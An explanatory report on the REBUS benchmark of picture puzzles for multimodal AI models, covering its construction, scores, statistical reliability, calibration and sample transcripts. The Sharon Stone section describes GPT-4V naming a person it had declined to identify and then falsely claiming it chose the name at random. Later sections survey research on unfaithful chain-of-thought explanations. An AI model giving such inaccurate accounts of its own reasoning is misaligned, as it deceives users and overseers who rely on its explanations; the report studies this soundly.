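# The REBUS benchmark: testing multimodal AI models on picture puzzles

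## How the REBUS puzzles work and how the test was built

A rebus is a puzzle that encodes a word or phrase in pictures, letters and symbols. The REBUS benchmark is a fixed set of 333 handmade rebuses for comparing AI models. Andrew Gritsevskiy of Cavendish Labs and nine co-authors built it to test multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4V solved 24.0% of the puzzles and its successor, GPT-4o, solved 41.7%, compared with 82.0% for seven people paid to try them. Newer models have long since replaced both GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

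Cavendish Labs is a research nonprofit that started in Vermont to work on AI safety and pandemic prevention. According to *Curriculum Vitae* (Gritsevskiy, 2025), Gritsevskiy became research director there in 2022, with duties that included a multimodal evaluation project, and has been working on a doctorate in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison since 2024.

*REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) opens by recalling that when Google announced its Gemini model in late 2023, it showed the model solving rebuses. Laughing Squid's *An Impressive Hands-On Demo of Gemini, A Fully Interactive Multimodal AI Model* describes how Gemini had to guess the name of a movie from wordplay hidden in a set of images. A demonstration like that proves that a model can solve at least one rebus, but it gives no failure rate, and viewers can't tell how many puzzles Google tried.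 Measuring the failure rate requires testing a model on a few hundred unfamiliar puzzles and counting the right answers.

The first version of *REBUS* (2024) went online on 11 January 2024, with results for eight models. The revised version, dated 3 June 2024, covers sixteen models, including GPT-4o, and adds a human baseline, the score of people on the same puzzles. Its first page is marked "Preprint. Under review." Gritsevskiy's January 2025 list of papers names a journal or conference for several other works but still lists REBUS as a preprint, and no later publication has been found.

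### From pictures to letters

Jack Clark explains one of the puzzles in *Import AI 356*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. The category is Marine life. The puzzle shows the planet Mars with "-S" next to it, then a plus sign, then a chain-link fence with "-K" next to it.

The planet is the easier part, since MARS without its S is MAR. The fence is harder because the obvious word, FENCE, has no K to remove. CHAINLINK has one, but removing it produces MARCHAINLIN, which is not a sea creature. LINK without its K is LIN, and MAR plus LIN makes MARLIN, a large ocean fish. Nothing in the image shows that the fence should be called a link, so the solver has to try names until the letters work out and the result fits the category. The people who rated the puzzles for difficulty put this one in the middle group.

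Some rebuses don't spell out their answers exactly. In one that Gritsevskiy and colleagues describe, a picture of a forest comes before a bowl of gumbo, the Louisiana stew, with the letter O subtracted. This gives "forest gumb", which the solver has to say aloud to recognise the movie *Forrest Gump*, despite the missing R and the B in place of a P. The solver therefore has to tolerate some misspelling, but not so much that wrong titles also seem to fit.

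Another example has the fictional character Batman as its answer. A solver might correctly identify the two images as Megachiroptera, the large fruit bats, and Einstein, but the puzzle only works if they are read as BAT and MAN. Someone who saw just a bat and a man would probably solve it sooner. The puzzle is awkward because the first reading is correct, so looking harder at the pictures won't reveal a mistake. The solver has to notice that the reading doesn't produce an answer and try more general words.

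The authors name six abilities that the puzzles call for:

- Multi-step visual reasoning. The arrangement of the images carries information, and the solver must infer from it which operations to perform on which words.
- Spelling. Removing the K from LINK requires an accurate record of the letters in LINK. People take this for granted, but language models process text in chunks that often span several letters.
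- Hypothesis testing, as in giving up on Megachiroptera.
- World knowledge, which covers facts about real places, people and works that a puzzle assumes the solver knows or can look up.
- Grounded image recognition, or working out what a picture is there for. A photograph of a group of lions might stand for "lion", "big cats", "savanna" or "pride".
- Understanding human intent. The solver needs a sense of which answers, and which steps towards them, a puzzle's author could plausibly have thought of.

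These skills overlap a good deal, and choosing LINK over FENCE draws on at least three of them. The benchmark also does not measure them separately, since each puzzle is marked only right or wrong. A model that fails on MARLIN may have misread the fence, lost track of a letter, or stuck with FENCE and guessed at a fish. To tell these failures apart, someone has to read what the model wrote before its answer.

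### What is in the set

Every puzzle is original. Well-known rebuses appear on many websites with their solutions, so a model could have learned the answers in training instead of reasoning them out. Gritsevskiy and colleagues credit nine contributors with the images, but the code repository for *REBUS* names ten creators, the same ten people listed as authors on the revised version. The creators drew some rebuses by hand and some on a computer, and assembled others from public domain images. Digital puzzles far outnumber hand-drawn ones because they are quicker to make.

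The authors count 13 categories of puzzle, including cities, towns in Massachusetts, famous movies, marine life, composers, food, Christmas songs and stations of the MBTA, Boston's public transport system. Massachusetts, a favourite subject of one of the authors, is heavily overrepresented. Their results by category have only 11 headings, one of them "Misc", which presumably includes the smallest categories.

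Of the 333 puzzles, 191 are easy, 114 medium and 28 hard. The harder ones require more detailed image recognition, more advanced reasoning, or both. Human solvers assigned these levels by subjective judgment. The paper notes that models did worse on the puzzles people had rated harder, which gives the labels some support. Judging by the published samples, the obscurity of the answer also seems to affect difficulty. BUCKLAND, a Massachusetts town, and DIE HARD are easy, and MARLIN and the MBTA station MISSION PARK are medium. The two hard samples are ASHGABAT and NGERULMUD, the capitals of Turkmenistan and Palau. A solver who has never heard of Ngerulmud can add and remove all the right letters and still doubt the answer.

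The hard group is also small, with only 28 puzzles. One more correct answer raises a model's score on it by 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models there mean very little.

The authors also labelled each puzzle for three properties that they regard as more advanced.

The first is inexact spelling, as in "forest gumb". The second is a specific reference, such as a particular city's skyline or a particular celebrity's face. A puzzle counts as having a specific reference if most human solvers needed a reverse image search (a search that starts from a picture instead of words) for any part of it. This rule is practical, but it makes the label depend on what one group of solvers happened to know, and solvers from other cities would have labeled some puzzles differently.

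The third property is that the puzzle requires reading, which here means interpreting more text than a few single letters. A picture of a plant with "-PL" beside it, which gives ANT, does not count. A puzzle does count if the solver must recognise a mathematical formula as Sylow's third theorem, a result in group theory, a branch of algebra.

At least one of the three properties applies to 238 puzzles, or 71.5% of the set. The other 95 spell their answers exactly, as MARLIN does, and need neither a look-up nor any real reading. The percentages reported for each group imply that about 136 puzzles have inexact spelling, 107 have a specific reference and 45 require reading. These counts add up to 288 rather than 238, so a fair number of puzzles have more than one property.

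Cavendish Labs' public dataset, *REBUS*, has a row for each puzzle with the image, the solution, the category, the difficulty, the three properties and the puzzle's author. An "Also accept" column lists alternative answers that should count as correct.

### How the authors put the puzzles to the models

Each model received the image and a short prompt. The test was zero-shot, which means that the models saw no solved examples beforehand. The prompt describes the puzzle as a play on words based on images that may involve text, logical operators and the addition or subtraction of letters. It then gives the category and adds that a correct answer has to match it. The rest of the prompt offers encouragement ("Take a deep breath, and let's begin"), allows the model to think for as long as it wants, and asks for the final answer inside triple curly braces so that it is easy to find at the end of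 a long reply.

The category narrows the possible answers. The answer to the MARLIN puzzle must be a sea creature, for example, which rules out MARCHAINLIN. But the category also lets a model that has recognised only half of a puzzle guess the answer by picking a town or fish it knows that roughly fits.

The models got no list of possible answers. Gritsevskiy and colleagues present this as a compromise between the two usual formats. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they anchor a model to the options given. Free-response questions reveal more about a model's reasoning and knowledge, but they are hard to score because someone has to decide whether each answer is good enough. A rebus has one clearly correct answer, so the model can respond freely and its answer is still easy to mark. The "Also accept" column suggests that the answers are not always so clear-cut, but comparing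 a reply with one or two accepted solutions is still far easier than grading an essay.

Leaving out the options also makes low scores informative. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing would score 25%, slightly more than GPT-4V's 24.0%. Without options, guessing at random among the world's cities would score practically nothing, so GPT-4V must have been getting some information from the pictures. Options would also have spoiled the puzzles, because a solver given MARLIN and three other fish could check each name against the images without needing to discover that the fence is a link.

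Two of the researchers' choices favour the models. They used similar prompts throughout but tried modest rewording when the default prompt produced bad results, and they reported only each model's best result across all the prompts. Choosing the best of several attempts on the same puzzles used for the score tends to raise it, since some of the difference between attempts is luck. This helped models that had done badly at first, so it probably narrowed the gap between weak and strong models a little.

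The authors' other choice was to record their best guess at a model's answer when the model left out the braces, rather than mark the answer wrong. This matters most for the weaker models, which might otherwise have failed for reasons unrelated to rebuses. The authors also tried Fuyu-8B but left it out of the results because they could not get any reasonable output from it.

The set-up also held the models back by giving them only the image and the prompt. The benchmark's creators suggest that reverse image look-up, access to the spelling of words and phonetic transcriptions could all raise the scores. Each aid matches a difficulty they built into the puzzles: specific references, letter arithmetic and answers like "forest gumb" that work only when read aloud.

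## What models and people scored

The sixteen models in the revised version of *REBUS* solved between 0.6% and 41.7% of the puzzles. The table gives the percentages that Gritsevskiy and colleagues published for the five best models, the best open model (one whose weights anyone can download) and people. Anthropic made Claude 3 Opus, and Google made the Gemini models. The scores date from the first half of 2024 or earlier, and none of these systems is current.

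| Puzzles | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Pro | LLaVa-1.6-34B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 333 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 17.4 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Easy (191) | 84.8 | 52.4 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Medium (114) | 84.1 | 32.5 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Hard (28) | 53.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

The percentage scores correspond to 273 of the 333 puzzles for people, 139 for GPT-4o and 80 for GPT-4V. LLaVa-1.6-34B solved nine, and the other six open models solved between two and six each. GPT-4o solved 37 more easy puzzles and 22 more medium ones than GPT-4V, and each of the two solved two hard ones.

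People did almost equally well on easy and medium puzzles, which is odd because the difficulty labels came from human judgment. GPT-4o and GPT-4V both scored about 20 points lower on medium puzzles than on easy ones. Perhaps medium puzzles mainly take people longer, which the score doesn't measure.

### The seven human solvers

The first version of *REBUS* had no human baseline. Its claim that human reasoning generalises to rebuses "with comparative ease" rested on the authors' own test-solving. People who write rebuses for a benchmark are probably better at solving them than most, and these authors also knew more Massachusetts towns than most people do.

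For the revised version, Gritsevskiy and colleagues paid seven participants to try 45 to 50 puzzles each, so about one person attempted each puzzle in the set. Participants had up to five minutes per puzzle and could use the internet, including reverse image search, but no AI tools.

The result supports the earlier remark, at least for people with a search engine. But the 82.0% pools the results of seven people who each attempted a different portion of the benchmark, so it is not any one person's score on the whole. If one portion went badly, nobody can tell whether its puzzles were harder or its solver was weaker. Each participant also had only about four puzzles from the hard group.

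Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set a much higher standard for human baselines: a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, all doing the same tasks as the AI system. Researchers could then work out what percentage of people the system outperforms. The REBUS study can't provide that percentage, because no participant attempted the whole set. It does show that a handful of paid participants could solve most of the puzzles quickly, so the models didn't fail because the puzzles were unsolvable.

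### How much of the difference could be luck

Any score on 333 puzzles depends partly on which 333 puzzles the authors happened to make. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* puzzles right, the standard error of that estimate is

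√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. For GPT-4V, the square root of 0.24 × 0.76 / 333 is 0.0234, which makes the margin about 4.6 percentage points. GPT-4o's margin is about 5.3 points and the human one about 4.1.

The margin for the gap between two solvers is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. GPT-4o leads GPT-4V by 17.7 points with a margin of about 7, so a lucky choice of puzzles can't plausibly explain the gap. GPT-4V leads Claude 3 Opus by 5.1 points with a margin of 6.2, and Claude leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 1.5 points with a margin of 5.9, so the order of these three models is less certain.

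These margins for gaps could be more precise. All the models attempted the same puzzles, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because models tend to miss the same questions and that shared difficulty cancels out. GPT-4V's lead over Claude passes the 95% threshold if the correlation between their results across the puzzles is above roughly 0.33. Miller's illustrative examples use correlations between 0.37 and 0.64, so the lead may well be real. Gritsevskiy and colleagues put model outputs in their public code repository, which makes this comparison possible.

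The simple margins are also too narrow because the formula assumes that the puzzles are independent. *Puzzled by Puzzles* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27.6% of them have a town in Massachusetts as the answer, so a model that knows those towns well gains on all of these puzzles. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large, using data from reading tests with several questions per passage and a maths test that repeats each question in several languages.

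The human results are also grouped by solver. If people's underlying ability at these puzzles typically varies by ten points either way, then with only seven participants, the margin of error on the human score would roughly double, to a little over 8 points. GPT-4o would still be about 40 points behind, so the conclusion that people outscore it would hold.

The formula is unreliable on the hard puzzles. For two correct answers out of 28, it gives 7.1% plus or minus 9.5 points, a range that starts below zero. For Claude 3 Opus, which solved none, it gives a margin of zero, even though 28 failures don't prove that the model could never solve a hard rebus. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests for which they knew the true ability, and found that the usual intervals missed it too often. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained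 the true value only 92.5% of the time.

One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. It gives a range of about 2% to 23% for two out of 28, and 0% to 12% for none. GPT-4o could therefore be several times better than GPT-4V on puzzles like these, or somewhat worse, and the tie would still not be surprising. The range for the human score of 15 out of 28 is also wide, from 36% to 70%, but it doesn't overlap with any model's.

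The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. GPT-4V solved 22.8% of the puzzles that spell their answers exactly and 23.5% of those that don't. Every puzzle belongs to one of these groups, so the overall score should lie between the two percentages, but it is reported as 24.0%. The subgroup figures imply 77 correct answers, whereas the difficulty figures imply 80. For Gemini 1.0 Pro the totals are 40 and 44. The tables must use slightly different counts, perhaps because the authors revised some of their judgments about which answers to accept. The three-puzzle difference changes GPT-4V's score by 0.9 percentage points, well within its margin of error, but Gemini's four-puzzle difference is about a tenth of everything it solved.

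### What the image search was worth

The human participants could look up a picture they didn't recognise or a list of towns in Massachusetts, while the models had only the image and the prompt. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing people and AI systems with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools, and REBUS departs from this. Some other differences favoured the models, which had no five-minute limit and were scored on their best result across several prompts.

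People outscored GPT-4o by 55 points on the 107 puzzles with a specific reference (86.0% to 30.8%) and by 33 points on the rest (80.1% to 46.9%). This difference would be expected if the lack of search tools hurt the models, since search should help most on puzzles with a specific reference.

The evidence that GPT-4o did worse on puzzles with specific references is stronger than the evidence that people did better. People scored 5.9 points higher on these puzzles, but the margin of error by Miller's formula is about 8 points, so they may not have found them any easier. GPT-4o scored 16.1 points lower, with a margin of about 11, so its drop is unlikely to be chance. The human lead over GPT-4o grew by 22 points, which also exceeds its margin of about 14. GPT-4V's score fell too, from 26.1% to 16.8%, though that difference only just exceeds its margin.

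The label applies to puzzles for which most human solvers needed a reverse image search, so people would have struggled with them without one. People who had the tool did fine on these puzzles, which suggests that it removed the difficulty. It is unclear how much smaller GPT-4o's drop would have been with the same tool.

Refusals to identify people may explain part of the drop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of the time. A model trained this way can fail a puzzle that starts from a celebrity's face even if it could otherwise have identified the person. Some of GPT-4o's replies to the puzzles contain similar refusals. A search tool would not necessarily help, since the model might still refuse to use the name it found.

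Image search is still a likely cause of the human advantage on specific references, but the study did not isolate its effect. Doing so would require testing a second group of people without search or running the models again with it. The first experiment would compare what people and models can do unaided, and the second would compare people with models as they might actually be used. Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, but they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator.

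Reverse image search can't explain the whole gap. People still led GPT-4o by 33 points on the other 226 puzzles, where most solvers didn't need it. But people could also use the rest of the internet, which could have helped with obscure towns and stations.

### Do low scores show weak reasoning?

Gritsevskiy and colleagues took GPT-4V's 24.0% as evidence that multimodal models reason poorly in new and unexpected domains. The argument is somewhat persuasive because the puzzles were original, people could solve them, and one might have expected a model that had seen similar letter games in its training data to score higher.

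A model can also misread a puzzle as well as reason badly about it. When OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4V on scientific images, they found that it could miss text or characters, overlook mathematical symbols and fail to recognise where things were in an image. It also sometimes merged nearby pieces of text. A rebus is made of small letters and minus signs next to pictures, so a model that made any of these errors would be reasoning from the wrong clues.

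Later work on other rebuses gives some idea of how much of the difficulty lies in seeing the picture and how much in working out the answer. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe each of 432 puzzles in a detailed caption without guessing the answer, then gave models the captions instead of the images. GPT-4o solved 16.0% of the puzzles from its own captions and 18.8% from the images. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), solved 41.1% from the same captions.

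GPT-4o's descriptions contained enough information for o4-mini to solve more than twice as many puzzles as GPT-4o did, which is good evidence that image recognition was not GPT-4o's only problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because o4-mini may also have learned more phrases, and the puzzles came from a website that could have been in either model's training data. It is also unclear from the descriptions how many of the remaining failures began with GPT-4o describing the wrong thing.

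Kraaijveld, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on *COLUMBUS*, a set of more than 1,000 multiple-choice rebuses. The models did better when given descriptions curated by people, but had trouble producing such descriptions themselves at the right level of abstraction. This difficulty is hard to classify as a failure of either seeing or reasoning. A model can see a chain-link fence correctly and describe it in detail, but if it never calls the fence a "link", the description doesn't help it solve the puzzle.

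Weak reasoning probably did hold the models back, as the REBUS paper claims, but the total REBUS score alone doesn't establish this, or that the puzzles' unfamiliarity was to blame. Testing the effect of unfamiliarity would require a comparison with familiar puzzles of similar difficulty, and well-known rebuses were deliberately left out of the benchmark.

The total score shows differences in overall ability on this kind of puzzle between people and every model, between GPT-4o and GPT-4V, and between the best proprietary models and the open ones. It doesn't measure separately the skills that a puzzle requires, and it hides differences that appear in the subgroup scores. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 16.8% of the puzzles with exact spelling but only 5.2% of those without it, while GPT-4V did about equally well on both. Gemini also solved just one of the 45 puzzles that required reading, while GPT-4V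 solved eight. Gemini's lower total therefore comes disproportionately from particular kinds of puzzle, although the labels don't identify which step went wrong.

### What GPT-4o's jump shows

The revised version adds the more optimistic conclusion that GPT-4o's score shows the progress of fully multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input in a single system. GPT-4o did solve 59 more puzzles than GPT-4V, but it is harder to support the claim that being fully multimodal explains the improvement.

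OpenAI says it first trained GPT-4V on a large dataset of text and images, then trained it further on human preferences, so including images in the initial training can't be what set GPT-4o apart. GPT-4o also learned from different data. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists web crawls, standard machine learning datasets and material from commercial partners, including paywalled content and archives. Better knowledge of places and films, more accurate spelling or a greater tendency to revise a first guess could each have raised the score. Attributing the gain to multimodality would require comparing two models that differ in little else, but OpenAI's models differ in many ways.

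GPT-4o solved about 1.8 times as many puzzles as GPT-4V, both among those with a specific reference and among those without. If the improvement had come mainly from recognising particular places and faces, it should have been larger on the puzzles with a specific reference. The even gain is weak evidence that GPT-4o had become better at several parts of the task.

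## What the models' confidence, guesses and explanations showed

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. To learn more from the failures, Gritsevskiy and colleagues also asked some of the models how confident they were, checked whether wrong answers were the right kind of thing, and read the explanations that came with them.

### How sure the models were

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Good calibration makes even an inaccurate model more useful, because people can tell which answers to check.

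The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4V and Gemini Pro were both highly overconfident. The revised version gives a Brier score for each of four models. This is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write it as

(1/*N*) Σ (*c*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)²

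where *N* is the number of answers, *c*ⱼ is the stated confidence in answer *j*, from 0 to 1, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states 90% confidence adds only 0.01 to the sum when it is right but 0.81 when it is wrong. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

The scores are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. One useful comparison is an imaginary forecaster that always states the model's true accuracy, *p*, whatever the puzzle. The squared difference is (1 − *p*)² for the share *p* of answers that are right and *p*² for the rest, so the average is

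*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This forecaster uses the model's overall success rate but can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Another forecaster, which is always certain, scores 1 − *p*.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Published Brier score | Always stating *p* | Always stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4V | 24.0% | 0.338 | 0.182 | 0.760 |
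| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.4% | 0.583 | 0.144 | 0.826 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13.2% | 0.754 | 0.115 | 0.868 |

GPT-4o only ties with the first forecaster, and the other three models do far worse. Those three would have done better by stating 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. If each had stated the same confidence for every puzzle, GPT-4V would have needed to state about 63% to get its score, Gemini 1.5 Pro about 84%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro about 93%, though it got only about one puzzle in eight right. Their real confidence presumably varied, but these figures give an idea of how large the errors were.

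GPT-4o's tie is better than it looks, because the imaginary forecaster was given the model's accuracy in advance and GPT-4o had to estimate its confidence without that information. The score alone doesn't show how GPT-4o achieved it. The model might have stated about 42% confidence for nearly every answer, which would be well calibrated but no help in picking out the right ones. Or it might have been overconfident overall but more confident when it was right.

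All of this depends on which version of the Brier score the REBUS paper uses. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score for weather forecasts. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, which makes every score twice what the modern formula gives. In his example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, compared with 0.21 under the modern formula.

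Gritsevskiy and colleagues cite Brier's article but don't say whether they used his original score or the modern version, which the table assumes. With the original, the scores for a forecaster who always states *p* would double to 0.486, 0.365, 0.287 and 0.229. GPT-4o would then beat that forecaster easily and GPT-4V would beat it narrowly, while both Gemini models would still do much worse. The modern version seems more likely because it fits better with the paper's description of GPT-4V as highly overconfident. That isn't conclusive, because an overconfident model can still score fairly well if it is much surer of its right answers than its wrong ones.

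Other tests from the period also found overconfidence. When Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision difficult questions about images, including some that involved counting objects, the models were overconfident most of the time.

Some later models gave confidence levels closer to their accuracy. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluates models, prompted OpenAI's reasoning models for their confidence in their answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The December 2024 version of o1 answered 8.0% correctly with an average confidence of 93%. Its successor o3 answered 20.3% correctly with an average confidence of 55%. The gap was much smaller, but o3's confidence was still far too high.

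The problem persisted in 2026. Wang and colleagues tested three small open reasoning models on maths questions and found that fewer than 5% of their responses had a confidence below 50%. Training one of the models with a penalty based on the Brier score improved its calibration, but its confidence still adjusted poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

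### Wrong answers of the right kind

REBUS also measures how often each model's answer belongs to the puzzle's category. "Paris" is an in-category answer to a puzzle about cities even if the solution is ASHGABAT. GPT-4o gave in-category answers 95.3% of the time, followed by Claude 3 Sonnet with 82.9%, Claude 3 Opus with 80.6% and GPT-4V with 78.3%.

GPT-4o's rate is so high that roughly nine in ten of its wrong answers must have been in-category. Someone who saw only the final answer would have very little reason to suspect it was wrong.

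Sonnet's rate was slightly higher than Opus's, although Opus solved more than twice as many puzzles. The authors speculate that Opus may have been inventing plausible-sounding towns, which would lower its rate because they aren't real members of the category. A model could make this mistake by following the letters in the puzzle without checking that they spell a real place, which is arguably closer to solving it than naming a real town at random.

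A model can answer in the right category without solving the puzzle, and this is clearest for the film puzzles. Most models usually named real films, but twelve of the sixteen solved none of these puzzles. In the first version's results, GPT-4V and the small open model LLaVa-1.5-7B each named a real film 92.3% of the time, but GPT-4V solved 7.7% of the puzzles and LLaVa-1.5-7B solved none. Those percentages imply that there were only 13 film puzzles, so GPT-4V solved just one.

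On the puzzles about Boston's public transport stations, by contrast, the six open models in the first version named a real station only 6.7% of the time on average, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. The authors suggest that the open models lacked sufficient knowledge of the stations. From the two categories together, the authors conclude that better world knowledge is necessary for improvement but far from sufficient.

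The film results support the second half of that conclusion well. The first half is probably true of many puzzles, but in-category rates are a crude measure of knowledge. A model that answered *Titanic* to every film puzzle would score 100% without knowing any of the films in the puzzles. The rate can also be low for reasons other than ignorance. GPT-4V named a food for only 20% of the food puzzles, though it certainly knew enough foods to name one every time.

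### The Sharon Stone puzzle

The paper's abstract says that models are "almost always incapable" of explaining a correct answer, and *Introducing REBUS*, an online summary of the paper, repeats the claim. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim, that models often misunderstand part of a puzzle they have solved. None of the three gives a count. The evidence presented is a handful of hand-picked transcripts, which show that such failures happen but not how often.

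One transcript concerns a puzzle that shows the actress Sharon Stone next to "- 6.35kg". A stone is a British unit of weight equal to about 6.35 kilograms, so subtracting STONE from SHARON STONE leaves SHARON, a town in Massachusetts.

GPT-4V first declined to name the actress, citing privacy policies, and then proposed assuming that she had a common first name, "such as 'Sharon'". It worked out that 6.35 kilograms was a stone, subtracted it, and gave the correct town. Under further questioning, GPT-4V maintained that it had picked the name at random or as a placeholder. With more prodding, it would "guess" that her surname was Stone and that she was an actress.

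The REBUS paper treats this as a failure of faithfulness, meaning that the written explanation did not reflect how the model reached its answer. The obvious interpretation is that GPT-4V recognised the actress and then made up an innocent source for her name. It could also have worked backwards, by looking for a Massachusetts town that is also the first name of a celebrity called Stone. The later guesses don't show which happened, since the weight in the puzzle already points to the surname. But neither route involves picking a common name at random, so the explanation is not credible.

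The authors' broader worry is that people could exploit this behaviour to extract information that developers have trained a model to withhold.

GPT-4o did worse on the same puzzle, although it was more open about the name. It wrote that it couldn't say who the actress was, then called her Sharon Stone. It converted the weight to 14 pounds and noted that this was about a stone, but it kept the part of the name it was supposed to remove and answered STONEHAM, another town in Massachusetts.

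Another puzzle showed a historical figure and a ham. GPT-4o said it couldn't identify the man, guessed he might be Peter the Great, and combined the clues into "Peterham". It then answered PEABODY, although the intended answer is probably PETERSHAM, a Massachusetts town whose name differs from "Peterham" by one letter.

### Three ways GPT-4o went wrong

The revised paper sorts its other examples into three types of failure. In the first, GPT-4o gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The puzzle starts with the Harvard logo and takes away ARD, the name of a German broadcaster, to leave HARV. It then shows a billboard and takes away BILL, shown by a photograph of Bill Clinton, and BO, shown by another picture, to leave ARD. HARV plus ARD makes HARVARD, which is a Massachusetts town as well as a university.

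GPT-4o recognised most of the pictures but missed the subtractions. It described the last picture as a thinking person, added everything up as "Harvard + ARD1 + Bill + Thought", and answered that the town was Harvard. That is the correct answer, so the benchmark counts the puzzle as solved. GPT-4o could get it right despite the faulty reasoning partly because the answer is the name of the first thing in the puzzle.

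This explanation is wrong about the puzzle, but it may be fairly faithful to what GPT-4o did. The reply openly shows the jump from a jumble of words to the one that happens to be a town. In the Sharon case, by contrast, the steps were mostly correct, but the stated origin of the name was not believable. Gritsevskiy and colleagues discuss both cases under "faithlessness", but a reader deciding whether to trust an explanation has to consider the two problems separately.

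In the second type of failure, GPT-4o recognises the parts of a puzzle but can't combine them. One film puzzle showed a pot of soup, the Chinese numerals for one, three, four and five, and the male symbol. The answer is almost certainly *Superman*, from SOUP, ER and MAN, because the missing numeral, two, is pronounced "er" in Chinese. GPT-4o wrote down nearly everything it needed, including the missing two and its pronunciation, but it considered *Two Mules for Sister Sara*, reduced the clues to "Men" and "Pot", and answered "Harry Potter".

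In the third type, it misreads the parts. A city puzzle showed two periodic tables with bromine (Br) and potassium (K) highlighted, along with an @ sign, a kiss and some lava. The intended answer is presumably BRATISLAVA, from BR, AT, KISS without its K, and LAVA. GPT-4o mistook the highlighted elements in the first table for oxygen and argon, and assumed the second table showed the same ones. It arrived at "Osaka Volcano" and then settled on OSAKA.

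GPT-4o correctly identified the @ sign, the kiss and the lava, and even its mistaken clues don't spell Osaka, so the misreading doesn't fully explain its answer. As in the Harry Potter reply, it ended by abandoning the clues for a familiar name that roughly fitted the category. If it did this often, that would help explain why 95.3% of its answers were in the right category although it solved fewer than half the puzzles. Someone could use the public outputs to count how many of its wrong answers end this way.

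### Later evidence on explanations

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence about faithfulness than selected transcripts. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added misleading cues to questions about images and checked whether models mentioned the cues that had changed their answers. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cues much more often than other models, but they still mentioned visual cues less often than written ones.

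*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested explanations by removing an object from each picture. Across eight open models, explanations were only slightly more likely to mention the object when removing it had a large effect on the answer. When models wrote the explanation before the answer, as in REBUS, the correlation between an object's effect and its mention in the explanation averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

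A model that is more open about what influenced its answers doesn't necessarily answer better either. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave one model 50 pictures with misleading marks, then added a misleading written hint. The model chose the suggested wrong answer 44 times without the hint and 49 times with it, while the number of those answers that mentioned no cue fell from 40 to 6.

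*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint. Similarly, a short explanation of a rebus may leave out a step without misrepresenting the rest.

### What the authors thought would help

The transcripts suggest where some of the aids that Gritsevskiy and colleagues proposed might help. A phonetic tool that read "soup-er-man" aloud could have led GPT-4o to *Superman*, and a spelling tool could have done SHARON STONE minus STONE correctly if the model gave it the right subtraction.

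The authors were more excited about guided visual search, in which a model goes back to the image as often as it needs to instead of extracting information from it once. Their example was V*, a 2023 system that searches an image over several rounds. They compared this to how people solve rebuses, looking over the whole puzzle, forming a guess, and then zooming in on the parts that don't seem to fit. GPT-4o might have corrected oxygen to bromine if it had looked at the periodic tables again, but only if it had first treated "Osaka Volcano" as a sign that something was wrong.

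## What later researchers made of REBUS

When the first version of the REBUS paper came out in January 2024, Clark wondered whether the puzzles were "a useful proxy test for a general visual-language intelligence". Clark found some of them embarrassingly hard and compared them to the cryptic crosswords that college friends did for fun but Clark could never manage. Many clever people can't do cryptic crosswords, which is a reason to doubt that rebuses test general intelligence. Clark still thought that success on rebuses might go along with a real ability to generalise, and suggested returning to the question once models scored above 80%. People later scored 82.0%, close to that threshold.

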